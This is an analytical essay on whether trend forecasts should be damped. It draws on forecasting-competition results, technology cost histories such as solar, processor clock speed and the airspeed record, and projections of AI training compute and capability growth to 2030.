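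He recommends fitting the damped trend to every series first and using it as a benchmark for any judgment about causes. The benchmark guards against analysts seeing the causes they hope for. He admits that the damped trend may forecast too little change on strongly trending series, and the General Motors forecast shows that the fit can be badly wrong when recent data are misleading.

Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, object to applying any rule without looking at the data. They tested standard methods on 998 monthly M3 series from many forecast origins. The damped trend was the most accurate overall, followed closely by ARIMA. On series where the ranking of methods had been stable, ARIMA was about 35% more accurate than simpler methods such as Holt's, so forecasters could have gained a lot by checking which method had worked before.

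Their results also show that a clear trend is not enough reason to avoid damping. Of the methods tested on monthly series with significant trends, only the damped trend and ARIMA beat the seasonally adjusted naive forecast. The telephone circuits differed in that their trends were also steady.

### An exponential trend in real time

Epidemics are hard to forecast with either damped or undamped trends because the causes of the trend change. As Armstrong and Collopy explain, more cases early on mean more people who can spread the disease, so growth leads to further growth. Later, immunization and other measures counteract the trend.

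Petropoulos and Makridakis, in *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19* (2020), forecast the worldwide number of confirmed cases ten days ahead, repeating the exercise every ten days from the beginning of February 2020. They chose exponential smoothing with an undamped multiplicative trend, partly because they considered underestimating a pandemic more dangerous than overestimating it. Their first forecast was much too high, as the growth rate in China fell. Their mid-March forecast was too low, as the virus spread through Europe and the United States.

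A rough calculation suggests that damping would have helped in February and hurt in March. Confirmed cases rose by about 21% on January 31 and by about 6% on March 11. The table extends those daily rates for ten days, with and without damping on a log scale.

| Confirmed cases worldwide | February 10 | March 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Undamped exponential trend | 67,000 | 226,000 |
| Damped, φ = 0.9 applied daily | 30,000 | 177,000 |
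| Actual count | 43,000 | 305,000 |

These figures are only illustrative, since a real smoothing method would average growth over several days. In February the actual count was between the two forecasts, closer to the damped one. In March it was well above both, and damping made the error larger. No fixed φ would have suited both dates. A forecaster needed to know whether the outbreak was being contained or was reaching new countries, and how much testing was expanding, since the counts included only confirmed cases.

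### Where damping should help

Damping should help most when the trend is unreliable. Collopy and Armstrong found that Holt's method had errors 50% larger than the naive forecast's on 22 yearly M1 series without a statistically significant trend. Gardner advises dropping the trend when the fitted φ is below about 0.5.

Not knowing what causes a trend is a reason to damp it moderately, but not to ignore it. On the M1 series whose causes Armstrong and Collopy could not identify, even Holt's undamped trend beat the naive forecast. If an analyst knows the cause, the important question is whether it will last through the forecast period.

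Damping is also most useful to someone with many series and little time for each. Fildes and Petropoulos cite a survey in which the median company forecaster handled about 400 series. Nobody can investigate the causes of so many, and slightly smaller errors on most of them can make up for large errors on a few strong trends that the method flattens too much. A forecaster with only one important series has time to study its causes and has no other series to offset a large miss.

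Short intervals between observations also favor damping, because temporary disturbances affect monthly sales more than yearly totals. For the same reason, Armstrong and Collopy expected causal knowledge to be less useful for monthly data.

The US Navy's stocks of repair and maintenance parts met all these conditions. According to Gardner, replacing trendless smoothing with the damped trend let the Navy hold 7% less inventory, a reduction worth $30 million. If it kept the same inventory instead, the average delay in filling orders fell from 32 days to 26. Holt's linear trend consistently overestimated demand and would have led to what Gardner calls "ridiculous levels of inventory investment". The costs of solar panels and computer chips, by contrast, fell for decades for reasons engineers could largely explain.

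## How well have technology trends been extrapolated?

Solar panels and computer chips resemble AI more closely than retail sales do, because their costs and performance have changed by large multiples. Researchers have tested trend extrapolation on dozens of technologies up to 20 years ahead, while the forecasting competitions covered at most six years.

### Two laws of falling cost

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. Researchers now also use the name when the cost of any technology falls by a steady percentage each year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, instead links cost to cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Each time that total doubles, the cost falls by the same percentage.

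In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared these two laws and four variants on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They had 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each technology. For each past year, they fitted the formulas to the data available by then and forecast the later years, which gave almost 38,000 errors to compare.

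Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as good. A formula using only annual production did worse at short lead times, and one using both annual and cumulative production did worse at long ones. A formula combining time with cumulative production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

Errors grew in a similar way under all the remaining formulas. If *e* is the error in base-10 logarithms and *h* is the lead time in years, their results are roughly

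√|*e*| ≈ 0.175 + 0.026*h*

A typical forecast was therefore off by about 10% after one year, by a factor of about 1.5 after ten, and by a factor of about 3 after twenty.

The two laws perform similarly because production has usually grown exponentially too. Suppose cost falls as exp(−*mt*) and cumulative production grows as exp(*gt*). Then cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −*m*/*g*, which is Wright's law. If cost falls 10% a year while cumulative production grows 40% a year, each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by about 20%.

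The two laws give different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially. In this example, if annual output stayed constant from now on, Moore's law would still forecast a 65% fall in cost over ten years, but Wright's law would forecast about 34%. The forecast from Wright's law then flattens like a damped trend, but how much it flattens depends on production instead of a fixed φ.

The data offer few chances to test this difference because production rarely slowed much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's, and that when one law's error was large, the other's was usually similar. These tests also gave Wright's law the actual later production figures, which someone forecasting in real time would have to predict.

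### How errors grow with lead time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the log cost in year *t*, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and nₜ is a random shock. The forecast for *h* years ahead is yₜ + *h*μ, a straight line on a log scale from the latest observation. The estimate of μ depends only on the first and last costs in the fitting period, because the costs in between cancel out when the yearly changes are averaged.

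If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock and the forecaster estimates μ from *m* yearly changes, the variance of the error is

*K*²(*h* + *h*²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the estimated drift. The effect of this error on the forecast grows in proportion to the lead time, so it matters most in distant ones.

| Typical error, in multiples of a yearly shock | 1 year ahead | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
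|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift estimated from 5 yearly changes | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| Drift estimated from 33 yearly changes | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.7 |

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only six years of data. The errors grew with lead time as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. This is probably because shocks tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. A version of the model with persistent shocks matched the errors well.

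Longer histories gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes, the longest history with enough data for a proper test. This suggests that rates of improvement were fairly stable, since old data would otherwise have made the forecasts worse.

Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although fewer technologies had enough data to test this. If the bias is real, a little damping would have helped at the longest lead times. Neither they nor Nagy and colleagues included a damped trend in their comparisons, so their results show that undamped extrapolation worked reasonably well, but not that it was better than damping.

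### A solar forecast made in 2013

Farmer and Lafond applied their model to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. The natural logarithm of the price had been falling by 0.10 a year, with a typical yearly shock of 0.15. The central forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is therefore 0.82 × exp(−1.7), or about $0.15 per watt in 2013 dollars.

With 33 yearly changes and persistent shocks, the standard deviation of the log error is about 1.03. The 95% interval extends two standard deviations, a factor of almost 8, in either direction, from about $0.02 to $1.2. Modules had about a 5% chance of costing more in 2030 than in 2013, despite a long history of falling prices.

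For 2023, the same calculation gives a central forecast of $0.30. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the 2023 cost at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or roughly $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The straight-line forecast was close but slightly too high. However, the forecast interval ran from about $0.07 to $1.25, so a much slower decline would also have been consistent with the model.

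Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues had earlier forecast that the full cost of electricity from home solar systems would be 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. Electricity from industrial solar plants typically cost about two-thirds as much, so the forecast implies around 2.3 cents for them in 2025, or about 3.5 cents after inflation if it was in 2009 dollars. The actual world average for large plants was 4.4 cents, according to Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*. The forecast was somewhat too optimistic, but the error is small for a forecast made 16 years ahead.

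### Energy models that expected a slowdown

Climate policy relies heavily on integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy and the energy system together. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 of these models' projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020.

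| Solar investment cost, 2010 to 2020 | Yearly fall | Total fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
| Upper bound on all projections | 6% | 46% |
| Actual | 15% | 80% |

Part of the problem was that modelers added limits by hand. Many models included a floor below which costs could not fall, or a maximum speed of construction. Without these limits, the models would have projected implausibly fast construction of solar plants as costs fell. Way and colleagues show that actual costs repeatedly fell below the floors. A published forecast that applied Wright's law in 2010 predicted 2020 costs far more accurately than the models did.

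Extrapolation can also be too cautious. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test on six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than both experts and the two cost laws predicted. Experts made the opposite mistake with nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond note that for decades, expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were about a third of the actual figure.

Way and colleagues added random shocks to Wright's law and used it to forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. In tests on past data, most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% intervals. Forecasts for electrolyzers were less accurate because the data covered a short period and were erratic. If the world moved quickly to clean energy, the interval for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 ran from about $2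 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

Baumgärtner and Farmer report that costs since then have typically stayed within the intervals. However, Farmer helped write both papers, and costs were unlikely to leave such wide intervals in only four years. The price of solar modules fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024. pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025) describes a review of 40 studies and 150 scenarios, none of which predicted this drop. Dardour and colleagues attribute it mainly to a huge expansion of Chinese factories, which pushed prices close to the cost of production. The drop may therefore overstate how much the technology improved.

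The average cost of solar electricity stayed at $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025. Installed costs fell by about 6%, but higher financing costs canceled the saving. One flat year is well within normal variation, so it is weak evidence about whether the solar trend has ended. The installed cost of large batteries fell by almost 30% in a single year.

Dardour and colleagues nevertheless expect a slowdown. They project that installed costs will fall by 41% for solar and 20% for onshore wind over the ten years to 2035, after falls of 88% and 59% over the previous fifteen, though they describe the figures as indicative. Both projections are equivalent to damping the past trend on a log scale with a yearly φ of about 0.81. Their reasons for expecting a slowdown include lower investment in factories and rising material prices.

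Baumgärtner and Farmer reach a different conclusion by splitting the costs into parts. For solar, the cost of modules and the other costs of building a plant have both fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install. If these trends continue, turbines will make up a shrinking share of the cost of wind power, which will level off near $35 per megawatt-hour. The cost of solar power will keep falling, to about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050.

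This argument gives a reason for the flattening, which the earlier floors lacked, but the level of the floor is still uncertain. Dardour and colleagues already put the average cost of new onshore wind power at $33 in 2025. That average gives most weight to China, where the cost was $27, and without China it was $51.

### Solar deployment

The best-known failure of a flattening forecast is the International Energy Agency's 2009 projection of world solar capacity. The world had about 23 gigawatts that year, and the agency projected 244 gigawatts for 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. In 2025 alone it added more than 500 gigawatts, over twice the total the agency had projected for 2030.

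Astral Codex Ten ranks the agency's solar projections among the worst cases of people seeing an S-curve too early. Year after year, the agency projected that solar construction would level off, but it kept growing.

The agency replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. They show the consequences of stated policies, and governments later adopted stronger ones. This is a fair defense of any single scenario, but it does not explain why the errors were repeatedly in the same direction. Way and colleagues also found that projected solar costs were too high even in scenarios with the strongest climate policies.

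The table compares the agency's projection with an extension of the trend, to show which would have worked better. Both start from 23 gigawatts in 2009. The extended trend grows by 40% a year, slightly below the long-run rate. For the agency's projection, the table assumes steady growth to 244 gigawatts in 2030.

| World solar capacity, gigawatts | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency, 2009 | 51 | 139 |
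| Damped on a log scale, yearly φ = 0.9 | 112 | 271 |
| Undamped exponential trend | 242 | 5,010 |
| Actual, approximate | 300 | 2,400 |

The undamped trend was the most accurate in both years, but by 2025 it was too high by a factor of two. The damped trend was too low by a factor of almost nine. Some value of φ between 0.9 and 1 would have been more accurate than either, but nobody could have known in 2009 which value to choose.

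Farmer and Lafond's own extrapolation of solar energy was also too high. Solar had supplied 0.22% of the world's energy and was growing by 42.5% a year, while total energy use grew by 2.6%. If both trends continued, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, which implied about 8% by 2024. In 2024 it supplied roughly 3% of the world's energy, or about 7% of its electricity. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

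In 2009, the data alone showed that growth was fast and had not yet slowed, but not when it would slow. Knowledge of the energy system at least gives a latest date for the slowdown. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that, at current growth rates, solar and wind would provide all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth must slow before then. The same reasoning in 2009 would have given no grounds for expecting an immediate slowdown, because solar was still a tiny share of the supply.

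### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic cycles it completes per second. The clock speed of Intel's desktop processors rose from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3,800 megahertz in late 2004, or about 39% a year. Then the trend stopped abruptly. In 2024, Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6,200 megahertz, and only in short bursts.

| Growth in clock speed, 2004 to 2024 | Multiple |
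|---|---|
| Undamped exponential trend | about 700 |
| Damped on a log scale, yearly φ = 0.9 | 13 |
| Actual | 1.6 |

Damping would have removed most of the error, but the forecast would still have been eight times too high. The cause was heat. The power that a transistor uses when switching is proportional to

*C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed how smaller transistors could run faster without making the chip hotter. If every dimension shrinks by a factor of 1.4, twice as many transistors fit into the same area. Capacitance and voltage can also fall by a factor of 1.4, which halves the power per transistor even if the clock runs 1.4 times faster.

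| Effect of shrinking transistors by a factor of 1.4 | Heat per unit of area |
|---|---|
| Voltage falls, clock speed rises 1.4 times | unchanged |
| Voltage stays the same, clock speed rises 1.4 times | doubles |
| Voltage stays the same, clock speed stays the same | rises 1.4 times |

By the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because at lower voltages transistors leak too much current when switched off. Raising clock speeds further would have made chips too hot to cool cheaply. Intel canceled a planned 4,000-megahertz Pentium 4 in 2004, and chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip.

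Clock-speed data up to 2004 gave no sign of so abrupt a stop. Engineers did know that heat was a problem. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger, an Intel executive, warned that chips would soon produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor if trends continued. He still expected processors to run at 10,000 to 30,000 megahertz within ten years. He understood the obstacle, but that wasn't enough to predict whether engineers would find a way around it.

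Transistor counts continued to rise, doubling every two years from 125 million in Intel's fastest Pentium 4 in 2004 to 92 billion in Apple's M3 Max in 2023, though the Apple chip also includes a large graphics processor. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a study that fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within the study's prediction intervals.

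Smaller transistors had driven both trends, but only clock speed also depended on falling voltage. A 2004 forecast of "computer progress" would have been right or wrong depending on the measure. AI chips, which perform many calculations in parallel, benefited from the trend that continued.

### The airspeed record

The official airspeed record rose as new kinds of engine replaced older ones, and has not changed since 1976.

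| Year | Record, km/h | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 755 | Messerschmitt Me 209, with a propeller |
| 1945 | 976 | Gloster Meteor, an early jet |
| 1956 | 1,822 | Fairey Delta 2, a supersonic jet |
| 1965 | 3,332 | Lockheed YF-12 |
| 1976 | 3,530 | Lockheed SR-71 |

Between 1939 and 1965, the airspeed record rose by an average of 5.9% a year. Had that growth continued, aircraft would have overtaken orbiting satellites, which travel at about 28,000 km/h, around 2002.

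Astral Codex Ten attributes the end of the trend to ramjets, engines that compress air by their own forward motion, reaching their limit at about 3,500 km/h. But the SR-71 had turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed, and its record was not a physical limit for aircraft. The X-15, a rocket plane, had reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, though it doesn't count for this record because a bomber carried it into the air.

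Each further gain in speed was much more expensive because air heats up as an aircraft pushes into it, and the temperature rise grows roughly with the square of the speed. At the SR-71's top speed, air that comes to rest against the aircraft reaches nearly 400 °C, so Lockheed built the plane mainly from titanium. At twice that speed, the air would reach about 1,500 °C. Meanwhile, governments had little reason to fund a faster aircraft because satellites could photograph enemy territory without risking a pilot, and because airlines had found that few passengers would pay for supersonic flight.

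By 1976, the airspeed record had risen by only 6% in eleven years, so a damped trend fitted to recent data would have correctly given a nearly flat forecast. But the record had also stood still from 1939 to 1945, then almost doubled over the next eleven years as jets improved. From the data alone, it was hard to tell whether the trend had ended or would resume with a new type of engine.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that a good engineer and a good economist could have predicted the end of the trend. The engineer could feasibly have done their part, because the physics of heating was well understood in the 1950s. The economist would have had to predict what governments would pay for during the Cold War, which is much harder. As with the causal forces in business series, a forecaster can know the direction of an influence without knowing when it will outweigh the others.

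### Which technologies get counted

People remember forecasts like these because they went badly wrong. Astral Codex Ten's list also includes United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon level off, but the rates kept falling. Every trend on the list outlasted predictions of a slowdown. One could make an equally striking list of trends that did slow, including clock speed, airspeed and nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond point out that a forecast of nuclear output based on production up to 1980 would have been far too high.

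The systematic studies reduce this problem by setting the rules for inclusion in advance. Nagy and colleagues used every series they could find that met their requirements. Both studies forecast from every possible starting year and counted all the errors, including those caused by sudden breaks in a trend.

Some selection bias remains. A product that fails early seldom leaves ten years of unbroken cost and production data. Farmer and Lafond also used each full series to decide whether a technology was improving, and excluded 13 of the 66 technologies, including nuclear power. This made them more likely to leave out a technology that improved at first and then stalled, although someone forecasting during the early years could not have known that it would stall. Way and colleagues say that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant.

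Some of the series also end too early to show a later slowdown. Many of the chemical series come from a book published in 1972, just before the oil crisis raised the price of the chemicals' raw materials. Of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond kept, 39 are chemicals or metals, and most of these became cheaper by less than 10% a year.

Only five of the 53 technologies fell in cost by 30% or more a year: transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Faster trends were also noisier, with a typical yearly shock that was, on average, about three-quarters as large as the yearly improvement, so a tenfold faster trend came with much larger errors. DNA sequencing improved fastest, and each year the same money bought about 2.3 times as much as the year before. The computing power used to train leading AI models has grown even faster than that, and so faster than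 any trend on which anyone has tested these methods.

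## Should forecasts of AI training compute be damped?

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Over four years, that interval compounds to a range of 256-fold to almost 1,300-fold. Epoch AI also reports that training compute across a broader set of models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Fitting a damped trend to such steady growth would probably give a φ close to 1.

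Comparing individual models can give a different growth rate. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020, and Grok 4, the largest known training run, took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. Compute grew only 4.3-fold a year between them, partly because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time. Companies also rarely disclose how much compute their latest models used. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, asks them to publish the figure for every model.

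### Spending, run length and chips

Training compute is the money spent per day of training, times the number of days, times the computation each dollar buys. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training a leading model has grown 3.5-fold a year, and that the length of training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year (interval 1.3 to 1.5). Daily spending has therefore grown about 2.5-fold a year (3.5 divided by 1.4).

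| Source of growth | Yearly growth | Share of total growth, log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per day of training | 2.5-fold | 55% |
| Computation per dollar | 1.49-fold | 24% |
| Length of training runs | 1.4-fold | 20% |
| Product of the three | 5.2-fold | |

The product is close to the measured fivefold growth, although the three estimates cover slightly different periods. Counting hardware gives a similar figure. *Slowdown After 2028* compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips planned for one OpenAI site in 2026. Total computing speed would rise about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Longer training runs add a factor of 1.4 a year, which brings the growth in training compute to about fivefold a year.

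### Which sources can last?

Training runs can't usefully lengthen forever. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If it starts training *T* years earlier, it gets *T* years of computation, but with the chips and methods of the starting date. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the value of the run is proportional to

*T* × e^(−*gT*)

which is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so *g* = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4. The best length is then about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, leading runs will reach it around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, yearly growth in compute would then fall from 5 to 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6.

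Spending has more room to grow, but there is still a limit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $40 billion a year and growing fourfold annually. If both companies kept growing at these rates until 2030, OpenAI would spend about $4 trillion a year and Anthropic about $10 trillion. Together that is roughly an eighth of what the world now produces, so it could happen only if AI had made the economy far larger.

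Leading companies can also outgrow their industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grows about fourfold a year while the world's stock of AI chips triples. A company can also shift chips from experiments and customer service to training. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that such shifts could sustain fivefold growth in training compute for another one or two years. Neither kind of shift can add to growth indefinitely, because a share cannot exceed 100%.

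Once the shares stop rising, training compute can grow only as fast as the industry. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year, and each dollar buys about 49% more computation each year, which implies about 2.5-fold annual growth (1.7 × 1.49). The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Its growth rate dropped and then held steady, rather than declining a little each year. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

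Cheaper computation is the most durable of the three sources. Even if budgets never rose again, it would increase training compute by about 50% a year. The gains are uneven, though. Computation per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. And hourly prices for renting chips rose about 30% in early 2026 because supply was short.

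### When would each limit bind?

The dates below assume that companies try to keep training compute growing fivefold a year. They are rough, and several depend on one another.

| Limit | Recent position | When it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Length of runs | 1.4 times as long each year | around 2027 |
| Leading companies' share of AI chips | top five held under half at the end of 2025 | 2028 to 2031 |
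| Finance | AI investment nearing $1 trillion a year | from about 2028 |
| Electricity | largest sites near 1 gigawatt | around 2029 |
| Memory and processor supply | demand growing faster than supply | by 2030 |
| Human-written text | leading models already use much of it | 2026 to 2032 |

We can estimate from OpenAI's record when electricity would limit training compute. Between 2023 and 2025, the company's electrical capacity roughly tripled each year while its computing power quadrupled, so each watt delivered about a third more computation every year. If that improvement continues and training runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in compute requires 3.75 times as much power each year. If a run needs 1 gigawatt at the end of 2026, a run two years later would need 14 gigawatts, rising to 53 after three years and almost 200 after four. All the world's AI now draws tens of gigawatts,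 according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The range for chips depends on how many companies compete for them. If the top five held 45% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and their share of the chips quadrupled in number each year while the total tripled, they would use all of it by autumn 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic alone, starting from 20%, would do so in 2031.

Memory may run short before electricity does. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with the analyst Dylan Patel, reports his view that memory and processor chips will limit AI by 2030, while US electricity will not. This is one person's forecast, reported secondhand, but Epoch AI does estimate that chip factories take four to five years to build, compared with two or three for power plants. Serving customers also uses chips that could go to training. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds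 that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, which makes it costly to reserve more chips for training.

People disagree most about finance. A gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. The Information calls capital the main bottleneck and reports a McKinsey projection that data center demand will reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would require nearly $7 trillion of investment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Both could be right if they apply to different years. The big cloud companies' investment was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on lenders and shareholders. If AI investment reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then only doubled every year, it would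 be $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of today's world output.

The supply of text is the least certain limit. A common rule of thumb is that developers make the best use of five times as much compute by training on about 2.2 times as much data. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that training would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers can partly avoid this limit by also training models on text written by other models and on problems with checkable answers.

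Construction times make the next two years easier to forecast than the years after. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build, so most of the large sites that will open by the end of 2028 should already be under way. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The largest known site now has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and the largest planned for January 2028 would have that of 3.7 million, which is growth of only about 2.2-fold a year. Companies could make up the difference by spreading one training run over several sites.

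Some factors would slow growth gradually. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, and that investors wait for results before paying for the next step. It expected these delays to push the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to 2035. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year in dollar terms. OpenAI's spending on compute has since grown about threefold a year, so the predicted slowdown had not begun by late 2026.

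### Slowing down on purpose

Companies or governments could also decide to train more slowly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The record since 2010 contains no agreed slowdown among the leading developers, so extrapolation alone cannot estimate how likely one is or how long it would last.

The effect of restricting training compute depends on the kind of restriction. If every company paused for six months and then resumed the old growth rate, compute at any later date would be lower by a factor of about 2.2. Holding growth to 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2026 would lower the 2030 figure by a factor of 16. A fixed limit on the size of training runs would stop growth.

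A pause can also be reversed. If chip factories and data centers kept expanding during it, developers would have more hardware when it ended, and training compute could jump back towards its earlier path. A damped forecast rules out such a rebound because its growth can only weaken. Rising prices and longer waits usually come before a physical shortage, but governments could agree on a limit, or abandon one, within weeks. Unless companies publish how much compute they used to train their models, as Ritchie asks, outsiders will also struggle to tell a deliberate slowdown from a shortage.

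### Three forecasts to 2030

If growth has stayed fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest training run at the end of 2026 will take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. The table compares three ways of forecasting from there. The damped forecast uses a yearly φ of 0.9. In the driver-based forecast, runs stop getting longer, but leading companies make up for this by taking a larger share of the world's chips and devoting more of them to training, so growth stays fivefold a year until the end of 2028. After that, their shares stop rising. In one version, spending then grows 70% a year with the industry, and in the other it stays flat. The last column assumes that runs stop getting longer and that each watt keeps delivering a third more computation every year.

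| Multiple of compute at the end of 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Power for one run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 5 | 25 | 125 | 625 | 198 GW |
| Damped, yearly φ = 0.9 | 4.3 | 16 | 51 | 146 | 46 GW |
| Drivers, spending grows 70% a year after 2028 | 5 | 25 | 63 | 160 | 51 GW |
| Drivers, spending flat after 2028 | 5 | 25 | 37 | 56 | 18 GW |

Constant growth is very hard to believe, because a single training run in 2030 would need more power than McKinsey projects for all the world's data centers. Even 46 gigawatts would be almost a third of that total, so the lowest row looks more realistic than the two above it. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that physical limits would allow a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. That is only 40 times the starting point and below every row, although the estimate predates much of the recent investment. Epoch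 AI is now more optimistic, and its current dashboard describes the trends as set to continue through 2030.

The damped forecast and the higher driver-based one nearly agree in 2030, but only because φ was set to 0.9. Across the textbook's usual range for φ, from 0.8 to 0.98, the damped multiple in 2030 runs from 45 to 456. Even with φ at 0.9, the driver-based forecast is 60% higher in 2028. Growth in the damped forecast slows from the start, to 4.3-fold, 3.7-fold, 3.2-fold and then 2.9-fold a year. Growth in the driver-based forecast stays at 5-fold a year for two years, then drops to 2.5-fold. No value of φ can produce that pattern, because any φ below 1 slows growth immediately. Refitting the method each year wouldn't help either, because two more years of steady growth would make a φ of 1 the best fit just before growth slows.

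The trend may not bend sharply. If companies could not compensate once training runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 4.1-fold in 2027 and 3.6-fold in 2028, very close to the damped rates. Several limits that take effect one after another can look much like smooth damping.

Uncertainty about when growth will slow also smooths the forecast. Suppose annual growth falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold, and the change is equally likely at the end of 2027, 2028, 2029 or 2030. Averaged on a log scale, the growth rates for 2027 through 2030 are 5, 4.2, 3.5 and 3.0. This is a kind of damping, but it starts at zero and strengthens as the limits approach. A constant φ implies that the trend is as likely to break next year as in 2030. For training compute, a forecaster knows enough about construction and spending plans to reject that.

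### How a slowdown would affect capability

Slower growth in compute matters mainly because it could slow the growth of AI capabilities. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates by how much, measuring capability by time horizon.

In their model, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, *A*. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute *E*:

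d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and a positive β means that relative gains become harder to find as algorithms improve. After some months of adjustment, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute. They infer that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, since both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If log compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

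The strongest assumption is that compute alone limits research. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. In a variant that includes human researchers, halving compute growth still reduces horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% when compute is the only limit.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms. On a log scale, time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, flattening somewhat at the top. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each family, or 95% after a correction for inefficient training. Most of the horizons were estimates from other benchmarks, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive.

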